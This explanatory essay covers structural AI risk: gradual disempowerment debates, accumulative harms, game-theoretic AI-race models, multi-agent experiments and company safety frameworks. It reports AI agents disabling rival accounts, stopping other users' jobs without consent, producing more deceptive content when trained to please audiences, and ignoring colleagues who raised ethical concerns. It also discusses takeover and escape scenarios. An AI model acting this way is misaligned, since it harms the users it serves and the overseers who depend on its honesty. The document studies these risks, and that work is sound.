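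Culture has also depended on people. Ideas need human beings to spread them, so an ideology that destroys the communities that believe in it tends to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and respond to one another's material would remove this limit. Kulveit and colleagues describe Sydney, an erratic personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, as an early example of a cultural pattern that spreads partly because machines reproduce it easily, though they thought the actual harm was small. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

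States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to an oil-funded state, which can give its citizens less attention. AI could also replace police and soldiers who might refuse an order, and predict unrest before it became dangerous. Governments would adopt AI anyway because their rivals were doing so.

Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that a healthy state could rescue people from a bad economy, or that voters could rescue a bad state. First, influence between the three systems can do harm as easily as good. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money for decades to shape both laws and attitudes. Second, a rescue can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. If it protects them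 from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they read and believe. If it gives them more direct control over policy, manipulated voters can do more damage. Third, the incentive to replace people is present in all three systems at once, so the system attempting the rescue is likely to be weakening too.

Individuals and countries that resist this lose out to those that don't. Rules that require human oversight reduce the value of AI, and the more they reduce it, the stronger the incentive to evade them. Kulveit and colleagues do not consider the outcome inevitable, and they propose taxes on AI revenue, limits on AI ownership and international coordination. But they say that aligning individual AI systems with their developers' intentions would not be enough, because each system could follow its instructions while society as a whole drifted. Of the writers who describe slow scenarios,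 they come closest to claiming that no AI system has to go wrong.

### Whether the powerful would lose too

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, tested that claim in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), rough notes written after a couple of days with the paper. He thought the most convincing versions of the claim either need misalignment or leave some humans in charge.

The loss of human wages would make some people enormously rich and many others powerless, but it would not disempower everyone. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human and can have AI invest for them. If AI systems do earn wages, competition among easily copied systems may push those wages down to little more than the cost of running them, and governments can tax what is left. People with money would also keep influencing culture through what they chose to pay for.

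Disempowerment is even harder to explain for the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of the main AI companies. Davidson could not see how they would all lose power if they had truthful AI advisers. There are few of them, they deal with one another repeatedly, and they would have strong reasons to agree on limits. Davidson asked for concrete cases in which competition forces such people to accept their own permanent disempowerment. He guessed, without a model or data, that the disempowerment of all humans with technical alignment solved was about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

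Jan Kulveit answered that whether gradual disempowerment requires misalignment depends on what "aligned" means. It can happen with aligned AI if the word means AI that does what its developer wants and approves, and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. It does require misalignment if "aligned" means carrying out the considered wishes of humanity as a whole, but hardly anyone uses the word so strictly.

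Kulveit also distinguished owning something from controlling it. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects Britain's taxes in the king's name, but kings, who once decided how to spend the money, now have almost no say. Property rights depend on a state that enforces them, so people who live entirely on investments depend on the state more than people who can also work. A colleague replying for Kulveit added that someone who can still earn a wage can survive losing their savings. On culture, Kulveit said that people in India and Pakistan with almost no money run anonymous accounts that influence right-wing debate in the United States and even what Elon Musk thinks.

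Another commenter thought the history of kings supported the opposite conclusion. Charles I was beheaded after fighting Parliament, James II was deposed, and Louis XVI was executed in France. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully because they had seen what happened to the others. The AI equivalent would be a violent takeover in some countries followed by surrender in the rest, which is much closer to the traditional picture of an AI takeover than to a gradual, peaceful loss of control.

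Kulveit's best answer concerns the leaders. A government's AI systems would have to be loyal either to the state as an institution or to particular people, such as the president. If the systems were loyal to the state, officials would gradually come to approve decisions that they do not really make. AI loyal to the president would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship, which citizens and other officials would resist. Davidson asked why officials would not notice that they were losing control and change the AI's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state would not pursue the state's official purposes, which include protecting its people. Kulveit's answer explains how officials could keep formal authority while losing real control, but not why they would fail to act while they still could.

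A co-author suggested that one reason is that they might not want to. A leader could accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI then does as it likes with their domain. As more people took such bargains, others would have to take them too to keep up. Here the powerful knowingly give up control to AI that has done everything they asked. This is the closest anyone in the exchange came to the concrete case Davidson wanted, though it requires many very powerful people to care very little about what happens after them.

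The same co-author then said that their real concern was a large alignment tax. Researchers might find a way to align AI, but competition would stop companies from using it. Christiano's argument against Critch also depended on this possibility, which leads to misaligned AI in control.

Davidson also tried to construct the strongest version of the paper's argument. In this scenario, about twenty leading AI companies and several blocs of countries compete. To keep up, people have to use AI systems that give them a tiny benefit and divert more than 99% of the value to the systems' own purposes. New ideologies excuse this, and customers prefer AI that flatters them to AI that tells them what is happening. Davidson found this more convincing than expected but still unlikely. It requires AI that is misaligned but doesn't seek power, and Davidson doubted that such a half-aligned state could last,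 because millions of fast AI researchers would either fix the remaining problem or be misaligned enough to sabotage the work, much as Shulman had argued in 2019. Davidson then tried a version in which alignment is solved. Companies know how to build truthful AI but stop offering it, because truthful answers make the companies look bad and customers prefer flattery. Davidson thought this was coherent too, but expected companies to want honest AI for their own use.

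### Many smaller harms, and resistance to them

In the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative account, a series of lesser harms weakens a society until an event it could once have survived destroys it. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with "decisive" catastrophes, such as an abrupt takeover. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which AI assistants manipulate people, digital and biological attacks become easier, surveillance spreads, trust declines, the economy becomes unstable, and people lose rights. Each harm leaves institutions less able to deal with the others, and eventually some shock causes an irreversible collapse.

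Preventing one kind of harm would not stop this scenario, because several others are doing similar damage. The scenario does not require AI with goals of its own, but it does involve bad actors, since someone has to carry out the attacks, and manipulation and surveillance are often deliberate too. A researcher could therefore classify much of it as misuse, but that category leaves out how the harms interact. Estimating the risk of each attack separately, as if society were otherwise healthy, would give a total lower than the risk from all of them together.

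Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues leave out the people who would fight back. Their scenarios contain feedback that makes things worse but none that corrects them, so society moves towards disaster with little opposition. Disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked revolt. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of similar resistance to AI in hunger strikes, attempts to poison training data, and American screenwriters' demands in 2023 for limits on AI. The workers now at risk include many skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than those earlier workers.

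Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union's labour protections and the Communist Party's control of China's economy would each change how AI spreads, so a single worldwide decline is unlikely. Jedlička adds that fear of powerful AI might cause a social upheaval, or "social singularity", before the technology arrives, and that this upheaval could redirect or stop it.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this in 2025. They asked whether people would notice and coordinate, and replied that companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and opinion, that AI would help states suppress protest, and that countries which held back would fall behind those that did not. Jedlička considers their treatment of conflict too brief. That criticism is fair, but it does not show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effect of the machine-breaking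 was often short-lived, that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that gradual disempowerment might continue for a long time before anyone rebelled.

The historical examples also come from economies that still needed their workers. The screenwriters had leverage in 2023 because studios could not make films without them. A strike by people whose work no employer wants would put no pressure on employers. So Jedlička's criticism is strongest for the early stages, when people can still withhold something, and weakest for the late stages that Kulveit and colleagues fear most. The effect of national differences is similarly uncertain. A country that protects its workers could become an example to others, or it could lose importance like the strict countries in Critch's story. The outcome depends on how much this protection disadvantages it against less careful rivals, a question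 that researchers try to make precise with mathematical models of AI races.

### Power in few hands without a coup

None of these scenarios yet describes a convincing way for all humans to lose control to AI that serves its owners. Christiano's scenario requires misalignment, and so does Critch's, unless a long series of small compromises counts as something else. Kulveit and colleagues make the best case for a separate route, but when pressed to explain how the powerful would also lose control, they fall back on leaders who do not care about the distant future or on a large alignment tax.

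If the alignment tax is large, the structural causes still matter a great deal because they make misaligned takeover more likely. A researcher who accepts this might raise their estimate of takeover and think more about agreements that would let companies be careful without falling behind competitors. They should not move probability from takeover to a structural category.

Davidson's objections do not rule out one structural pathway, which Davidson considered a real risk. AI could make most people's labour worthless, and governments could stop needing their consent, while a small number of owners and officials let the market take its course. No AI system disobeys anyone, and nobody plots a coup. Davidson treated this as a different mechanism from a deliberate seizure of power, although a coup would probably concentrate power further. The result could be an existential catastrophe if the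 oligarchy were permanent and callous, but not if it shared its wealth and later gave up power.

Davidson's factor of ten concerns only the disempowerment of everyone, so it does not apply to this outcome. In the invented 20% estimate, a risk ten times smaller than the 15 points for takeover would be 1.5 points, which fits within the 2 for "everything else". That would leave half a point for an unplanned oligarchy and every other omitted danger combined. Someone who thinks such an oligarchy is about as likely as misuse, at 3 points, would need to add 2.5 points for it, either by raising the total or by taking them from another category.

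## Mathematical models of AI races

Mathematical models of AI races have to specify how much a careful developer loses to a careless rival, which stories about competition rarely do. This lets researchers test Zwetsloot and Dafoe's claim that changing one actor often leaves the danger almost the same. They can make one developer in the model fully cautious, let the others respond, and compare the result with what happens when everyone is cautious.

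### Racing to the precipice

Many later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, because precautions slow a team down. The team with the highest score wins, and only the winner's AI matters. That AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

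A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, but considers losing to a safe rival as bad as a disaster if e is 1. The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners on safety. When μ is small, the teams are nearly equal in capability, and a little less safety can decide the race.

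Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team could gain by changing only its own. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. In the table, x is the winner's capability and Δ is its lead over the next team.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en) |
| Only its own capability | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] |
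| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] |

These formulas hold when μ is small enough that every winner takes some risk. The top row is the easiest to derive. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en).

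Extra teams also add danger in the model, because a team with many rivals is unlikely to win by being careful and so has less to lose by being careless. With μ and e both at 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80% if no team knows any capabilities. If every team knows all of them, the chance rises from 67% to 83%, because the best team's lead tends to shrink as the field grows. However, if teams know only their own capability and μ is large, more teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

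Knowing more about capabilities can also raise the risk of disaster. For two fully hostile teams with μ at 2, the chance of disaster is zero if they know neither team's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut corners to stay ahead. Knowing no team's capability is always at least as safe as the other two cases, though knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own when enmity and μ are both low.

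### One cautious team

The effect of one team becoming cautious regardless of its rivals follows from the payoffs in Armstrong and colleagues' model, though they did not examine it. Suppose team A has a capability of 0.9 and team B has 0.7, both know this, and enmity is 1. If A chose a safety level above 0.2, B would win while keeping some safety of its own. So A chooses 0.2 and wins, with an 80% chance of disaster.

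If A commits to total safety, its score falls to −0.1. B can then win with a safety level just under 0.8, so the risk falls to about 20%. If B commits to total safety instead, A can also be totally safe and still win, so the risk disappears. Adding a team C, with a capability of 0.6, changes these results completely.

| Who is fully cautious | Risk with A and B | Risk with A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
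| Nobody | 80% | 80% |
| Only A | 20% | 90% |
| Only B | 0% | 70% |
| Only C | – | 80% |
| Everyone | 0% | 0% |

The 2019 claim is false here with two teams, because either team can remove most of the risk alone, but it is true with three. If B drops out of contention, C is still only 0.3 behind A. If A becomes cautious, B and C race each other, and they are even closer together, so the risk goes up. A cautious leader can also increase the risk in a two-team race. If B were 0.8 behind A instead of 0.2, A's caution would raise the risk from 20% to about 80%, because B would have to take enormous risks to win and would be willing to take them.

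B's caution also works only if B can bind itself. Once A has slowed down, B could win by breaking its promise.

### Luck, and safer technology

In Armstrong's model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a higher score only improves a state's odds. It calls a race "decisive" if a small lead almost guarantees victory, and finds that decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners on safety improves a state's odds more.

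Luck also changes the finding about knowledge. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of states' capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. States that know each other's capabilities may find that they are close and cut corners, or that they are far apart and compete less hard. The researchers illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. When the Americans learned otherwise in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

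In an extension, the loser's safety also matters, for instance because both states test dangerous prototypes. If the two states' safety counts equally, the chance of disaster is still 50% when one state is totally safe and the other is totally careless. States are also less careful in this version, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions.

Allan Dafoe later helped build a model in which two states gradually learn about a risky technology (*Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022). At each step a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. If both wait until they have mastered the technology, there is no disaster. If only one waits, the other feels less pressure but can still cause a disaster alone.

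Making the powerful version safer reduces the danger of each deployment, but it may also lead states to deploy when they would otherwise have waited. In one numerical case with fairly low enmity, both states hold back from using the powerful version as long as each use has more than about a 20% chance of disaster. Below about 17%, both always use it. An improvement from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, although a much larger improvement would make it less likely. Safety research can increase the overall risk in this way only if the states had been holding back because of the danger.

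### When regulation helps

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers who copy whichever strategy is doing well. Careless developers work s times as fast as careful ones (s here means speed, not safety), but each careless developer has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains. In the basic version, the setback hurts only the careless developer, so a careful one protects itself but loses the prize and does not reduce its rival's risk.

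When the prize is large and near, the outcome depends on two thresholds for p, the probability that a careless developer loses its gains. Two careless rivals finish s times as fast as two careful ones, so both would do better by being careful if s(1 − p) is less than 1, which means p is greater than 1 − 1/s. But a careless developer who meets a careful one takes the whole prize, so carefulness spreads through the population only if p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s).

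If carelessness makes developers 50% faster, the thresholds are a 33% and an approximately 78% risk of a setback. Above 78%, developers are careful without regulation. Between the thresholds, regulation helps because developers end up careless even though they would all be better off careful. Below 33%, the speed is worth the risk, and enforcing safety makes developers worse off on average. Han and colleagues report that the results hold when rivals share the setback, but their analysis counts only benefits and losses within the race. A regulator worried about harm to everyone else would want to intervene at a much lower risk.

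Regulators may not know how risky a race is. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) therefore proposed letting developers choose whether to sign a binding safety agreement, and punishing only those who sign and then break it. In their model, this reduces dangerous racing without penalising fast development that is harmless.

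### Models from 2025 and 2026

In most recent models, rivalry makes caution hard to sustain. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes two countries that can each develop AI at a normal or an accelerated pace. Under some payoffs, either country would lose by slowing down alone, but both would gain by slowing down together. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found that when there are enough firms, they keep racing even though they expect the technology to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival, so it may as well try to win. In the same model, though, a firm that can credibly commit to caution leads its competitors to slow down too.

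The economist Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) is the most direct test of the 2019 claim. It models three companies that divide their computing power between improving their AI, making it safe and serving customers. A faster company is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company ruins all three. When all three race, they spend half of their computing power on improving their AI, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one company cuts this work to almost nothing, the other two reduce their share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. If all three do so, it falls to 6%.

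One company out of three thus achieves about a quarter of the risk reduction that all three could achieve together. Most of that reduction comes from removing its own share of the danger. Even if its rivals had not reacted, the risk would have fallen to about 61%.

Gan also found an effect like the one in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. If a regulator makes every company raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the companies respond by racing faster, and the risk falls only to 54%. Adding a speed limit for all of them lowers the risk to 4%. Gan therefore expects the White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 to do little to slow the race, since it provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit.

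In Gan's model, companies choose a pace once and keep to it. Restraint by one company can achieve far more if its rivals can see it and respond. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that advance until they decide to stop for good. Eventually the risk of disaster outweighs what either would gain by continuing alone. A company that stops at that point knows its rival will see this and stop too, so neither goes further. This is the clearest counterexample to the 2019 claim, but it requires companies to detect a stop quickly and trust each other to be rational. Both may race until disaster strikes if detection is slow, and they always do if trust is low enough.

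A later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that can pause and resume while safety research catches up. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, only restraint is stable when it is high, and either can last when it is in between. Hiding new capabilities makes restraint harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival reacts.

This may differ from Armstrong's finding that knowledge adds danger because Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety only once. Knowing that a rival is close can only frighten them, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see a rival slow down and do the same. There is some evidence that people respond to each other like this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players in a simplified AI race were more likely to choose the unsafe option when their rival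 had just chosen it.

Whether a larger potential catastrophe deters players from racing also depends on what their rivals will do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which players are undeterred however large the shared disaster would be. Racing makes sense if each player expects the other to go ahead regardless, but much less sense if holding back would persuade the other to hold back too.

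### What the answers depend on

One developer's caution can eliminate the risk, reduce it or increase it, depending largely on whose carelessness is dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice*, only the winner can cause a disaster, so a cautious runner-up can make a two-team race completely safe. In Gan's model, every company adds danger, so most of it remains when two are careless.

In Gan's model, competition for the prize and the shared disaster both raise the risk, because a company that speeds up improves its own chance of winning but counts only a third of the danger it adds. If speed no longer affected who won the prize, the risk would fall from 75% to 12%. If speed still affected who won but each company counted all of the danger from its own research, the risk would fall to 33%.

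The models also assume that developers must give up speed or computing power for safety. Without this trade-off, every team in Armstrong's model would choose total safety, regardless of the number of rivals. The assumption is realistic for some precautions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to less careful competitors. The models take as given how much developers must give up for the important precautions, which is the size of the alignment tax.

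These models don't establish the actual probability of catastrophe. The 80% in the worked race depends on the assumption that a totally careless winner always causes a disaster. If such a winner did so only one time in ten, fully hostile teams would make the same choices, but the risk would be 8%. Gan's 75% is an input, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan started from 25% instead, a common rule reduced the risk to about 4%. The models are more useful for comparing policies than for estimating danger, though the comparisons also change with the assumptions.

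The models also provide little information about structural pathways. Gan interprets the catastrophe as misaligned AI escaping control, while Armstrong and colleagues had in mind a powerful AI that its developers failed to make safe. In both cases, rivalry makes misaligned takeover more likely. *Safety Not Guaranteed* is a partial exception, since its disasters include wars that neither side intended.

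## Experiments with groups of AI systems and with competition between them

Models of AI races derive the behaviour of competing developers from assumptions. Researchers have also run experiments in which AI systems themselves compete or work in groups. These experiments can show whether competition or interaction leads AI systems to do harm when no user is malicious and the same systems behave acceptably alone. None of them measures the risk of a catastrophe.

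*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) can fail. Miscoordination means agents with the same goal fail to work together. Conflict means agents with different goals miss an outcome that would be better for some of them and worse for none. Collusion means agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as when pricing programs keep prices high. A remedy for collusion has to preserve useful cooperation, and *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on language models that collude in simulated markets, lists distinguishing the two as an open problem.

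To illustrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Although each copy followed its own rules correctly, together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

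Conflict is harder to prevent, because an agent that faithfully serves its user will still clash with others if their users want incompatible things. In a 2024 simulation that Hammond and colleagues describe, language models shared resources such as a fishing lake, and even the best models avoided exhausting them only 54% of the time. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which the company told three copies of one Claude model to rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. According to a trade-press report, *When AI Agents Clash*, the copies assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began disabling rival accounts.

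### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win customers, votes or attention. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the source. A model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of both versions.

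The table compares the original models with those trained by the second method, on products, candidates and articles that were not in the training data. GPT-4o checked the sales pitches for unfair or deceptive claims, and the other texts for figures that were not in the source.

| Task | Model | Contests won against the original | Texts with the problem, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
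| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist language in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts also increased. The relative increases sound more dramatic than the absolute ones. El and Zou's abstract reports 188.6% more disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism, although Llama's figures also show a trade-off. "Disinformation" is also a strong word for what the check detects. In one example, the post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, while the article gave it as at least 78.

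The gain in persuasiveness carried over to real people, at least for sales. In a test, 38 participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitch 56% of the time. The harms depended more on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of short biographies, deceptive pitches still increased by 18% on average and populism by 19%. But invented figures in campaign statements did not increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

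This is good evidence that training a model to please an audience can make it less honest, even when it is instructed to be honest. It is weaker evidence about competition, because both versions of each text came from the same model, and a monopolist that wanted more sales could have trained its model in the same way. Competition would give companies a stronger reason to train models this way, but El and Zou assumed that effect without testing it. The simulation also lacked some of the checks in a real market. Customers can return a product that isn't what the seller promised, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise fabrications.

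The training changed the models, so the harm is best described as misalignment with a structural cause. This harm resembles the first part of Christiano's 2019 scenario, in which AI systems learn to pursue whatever people can easily measure. If the effect grew with more capable models, that would be a reason to worry more about misaligned AI, but it would not by itself support a separate structural pathway.

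Competition can also affect a model through its input. In an experiment in *LCO* (2026), a paper on making AI agents safer, several agents wrote tweets, and GPT-3.5 chose the most engaging one after each round. All the agents then received that tweet as input for their next attempt, which strongly reinforced toxic content.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Groups can also do harm without rivalry. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams made up of copies of the same model on 12 business tasks. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on business goals and worse on ethics. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also judged the teams' proposals less ethical, giving them an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for the single agents'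 proposals. In the simulated consultancies, some agents raised ethical concerns or refused to take part, and the other agents ignored them and stopped emailing them.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models to look for the cause. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, which is fatal in the exercise if missed. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500. The researchers gave the task either to a single agent or to a project manager and eight programmers, all copies of the same model. The manager split the program into eight parts, one for each programmer. The researchers repeated each arrangement about 30 times per model.

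With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. It is therefore hard to predict how a team of copies of a model will do on a task from how the model behaves alone or how the team does on a different task.

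Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else, which is also seen in studies of human bystanders. Another AI model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often than single agents. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. The three behaviours statistically explained 84% of that difference, leaving 4 points.

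The researchers assigned the team structures at random but could only observe the behaviours, so that figure doesn't prove causation. The explanation works poorly for the recommender, where the same calculation reduced the gap only from 12 points to 10, a change that was not statistically significant. The score also treats the single agent's trade-off as the right one, although catching more sepsis cases meant spending more money.

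In Hammond and colleagues' terms this is miscoordination, because every agent had the same goals. It is an example of harm from a group whose members behave better alone, but it lacks the outside pressure that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described in structural causes. One operator owned all nine agents, could see the result, and had nothing to lose by reorganising them.

### One agent per user

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) ran up to five recent models through 77 scenarios in which several users shared a scarce resource. They compared a single coordinator for all users with a team in which each user had a separate agent. In some teams the agents could exchange messages, and in others they could not.

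In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget that was too small to run all their AI jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a single coordinator achieved 64% of the greatest possible value, a team whose agents could message each other achieved 30%, and a team whose agents could not achieved 7%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32%, 12% and 2%. Larger teams tended to stall. As Sonnet 5 teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

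GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without their consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Yet runs with such interference usually achieved more in total than runs of the same scenario without it, so hostile behaviour was unlikely to be the main reason that teams did worse.

When information reached the agents strongly affected results in two other settings. In a fully booked clinic, agents had to fit in urgent patients by moving routine appointments. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, teams using GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 57% of cases and the coordinator in 93%. When each patient explained everything in one call, the teams succeeded in 93% and the coordinator in 97%. In a setting with group food orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did. Someone had nearly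 always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but that agent often ordered before the message arrived.

The users had different goals, so some of these failures may count as conflict under Hammond and colleagues' definition. Most look more like miscoordination, because agents waited, missed messages or did not act on information they had. The comparison also favours the coordinator, which received every request directly. Paliskara and colleagues therefore show that dividing work among separate agents leads to worse results, but provide little evidence that rivalry leads agents to do harm.

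### Changing the group or changing the model

New rules for the group should help if these harms come from the way agents interact, and better models should help if the harms come from the models themselves. The experiments include remedies of both kinds.

| Remedy | What it changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat or mutual review (Srinivasan and colleagues) | How team members communicate and check work | No reliable improvement |
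| Safety lead plus a written safety specification (Srinivasan and colleagues) | Who has authority, and what the team knows | Sepsis teams matched single agents; recommender teams came close with four of the five models |
| Team lead for the shared budget (Paliskara and colleagues) | Who sets priorities | Better than leaderless teams of every size |
| No checkout until the agent has read its messages (Paliskara and colleagues) | The platform's rules | Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of runs that had failed before, against 46% after a plain rerun |
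| Stricter booking instructions at the clinic (Paliskara and colleagues) | Every agent's instructions | Opus 5 teams rose from 71% to 95% success; the coordinator managed 84% |
| A newer model, Claude Opus 4.5 (Shen and colleagues) | The model itself | The ethics gap nearly closed in two of three settings |
| Added safety constraints (*LCO*) | The individual agent | Less toxic content under competition |

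Changing the group worked best when the change addressed the specific fault. Making one agent responsible for checkout did no better than a plain rerun, because that agent could still order before reading its messages. On the sepsis task, the safety lead was one of the eight programmers, responsible for the whole program and allowed to edit any part of it. Telling all eight that they were responsible did not reliably help.

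Using better models was a less dependable remedy. Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap on the sepsis task, but three later models had gaps of 35 to 59 points, although the two studies organised their teams differently. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for OpenAI's models, but this is only limited reassurance because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini had trouble following the format for sending emails.

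The safety lead also complicates the 2019 claim that changing one actor often leaves the danger in place. Changing one agent's role removed most of the harm on the sepsis task, because the operator could give that agent authority over the others' work. Nobody can appoint such a lead for rival companies, and Paliskara and colleagues warn that shared workspaces that arise on their own may not have one either.

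A supplier can sometimes set a rule for all its customers instead. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the service refused the election task but accepted the sales and social media tasks. A campaign that wanted a more persuasive model could get around the refusal by training an open model, as El and Zou did in their main experiment.

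## What companies, governments and users have been seen to do

The competitors in those experiments were AI models with invented customers and budgets. AI companies compete for real money, and since 2025 several have said publicly that their rivals' conduct affects their own safety work. Such statements can be self-serving, so it helps to compare them with what the companies did next.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

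Leading AI companies publish frameworks describing the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It set four conditions: it would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

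The clause would never let OpenAI become the least careful company if it kept its safeguards stricter than the rival's. If every developer had the same clause and obeyed it, nobody could use it, because each would be waiting for another to go first. The danger comes from a developer that has made no such promise, since how far the others may lower their standards depends on what that developer does. OpenAI would also be the judge of whether it had met its own conditions.

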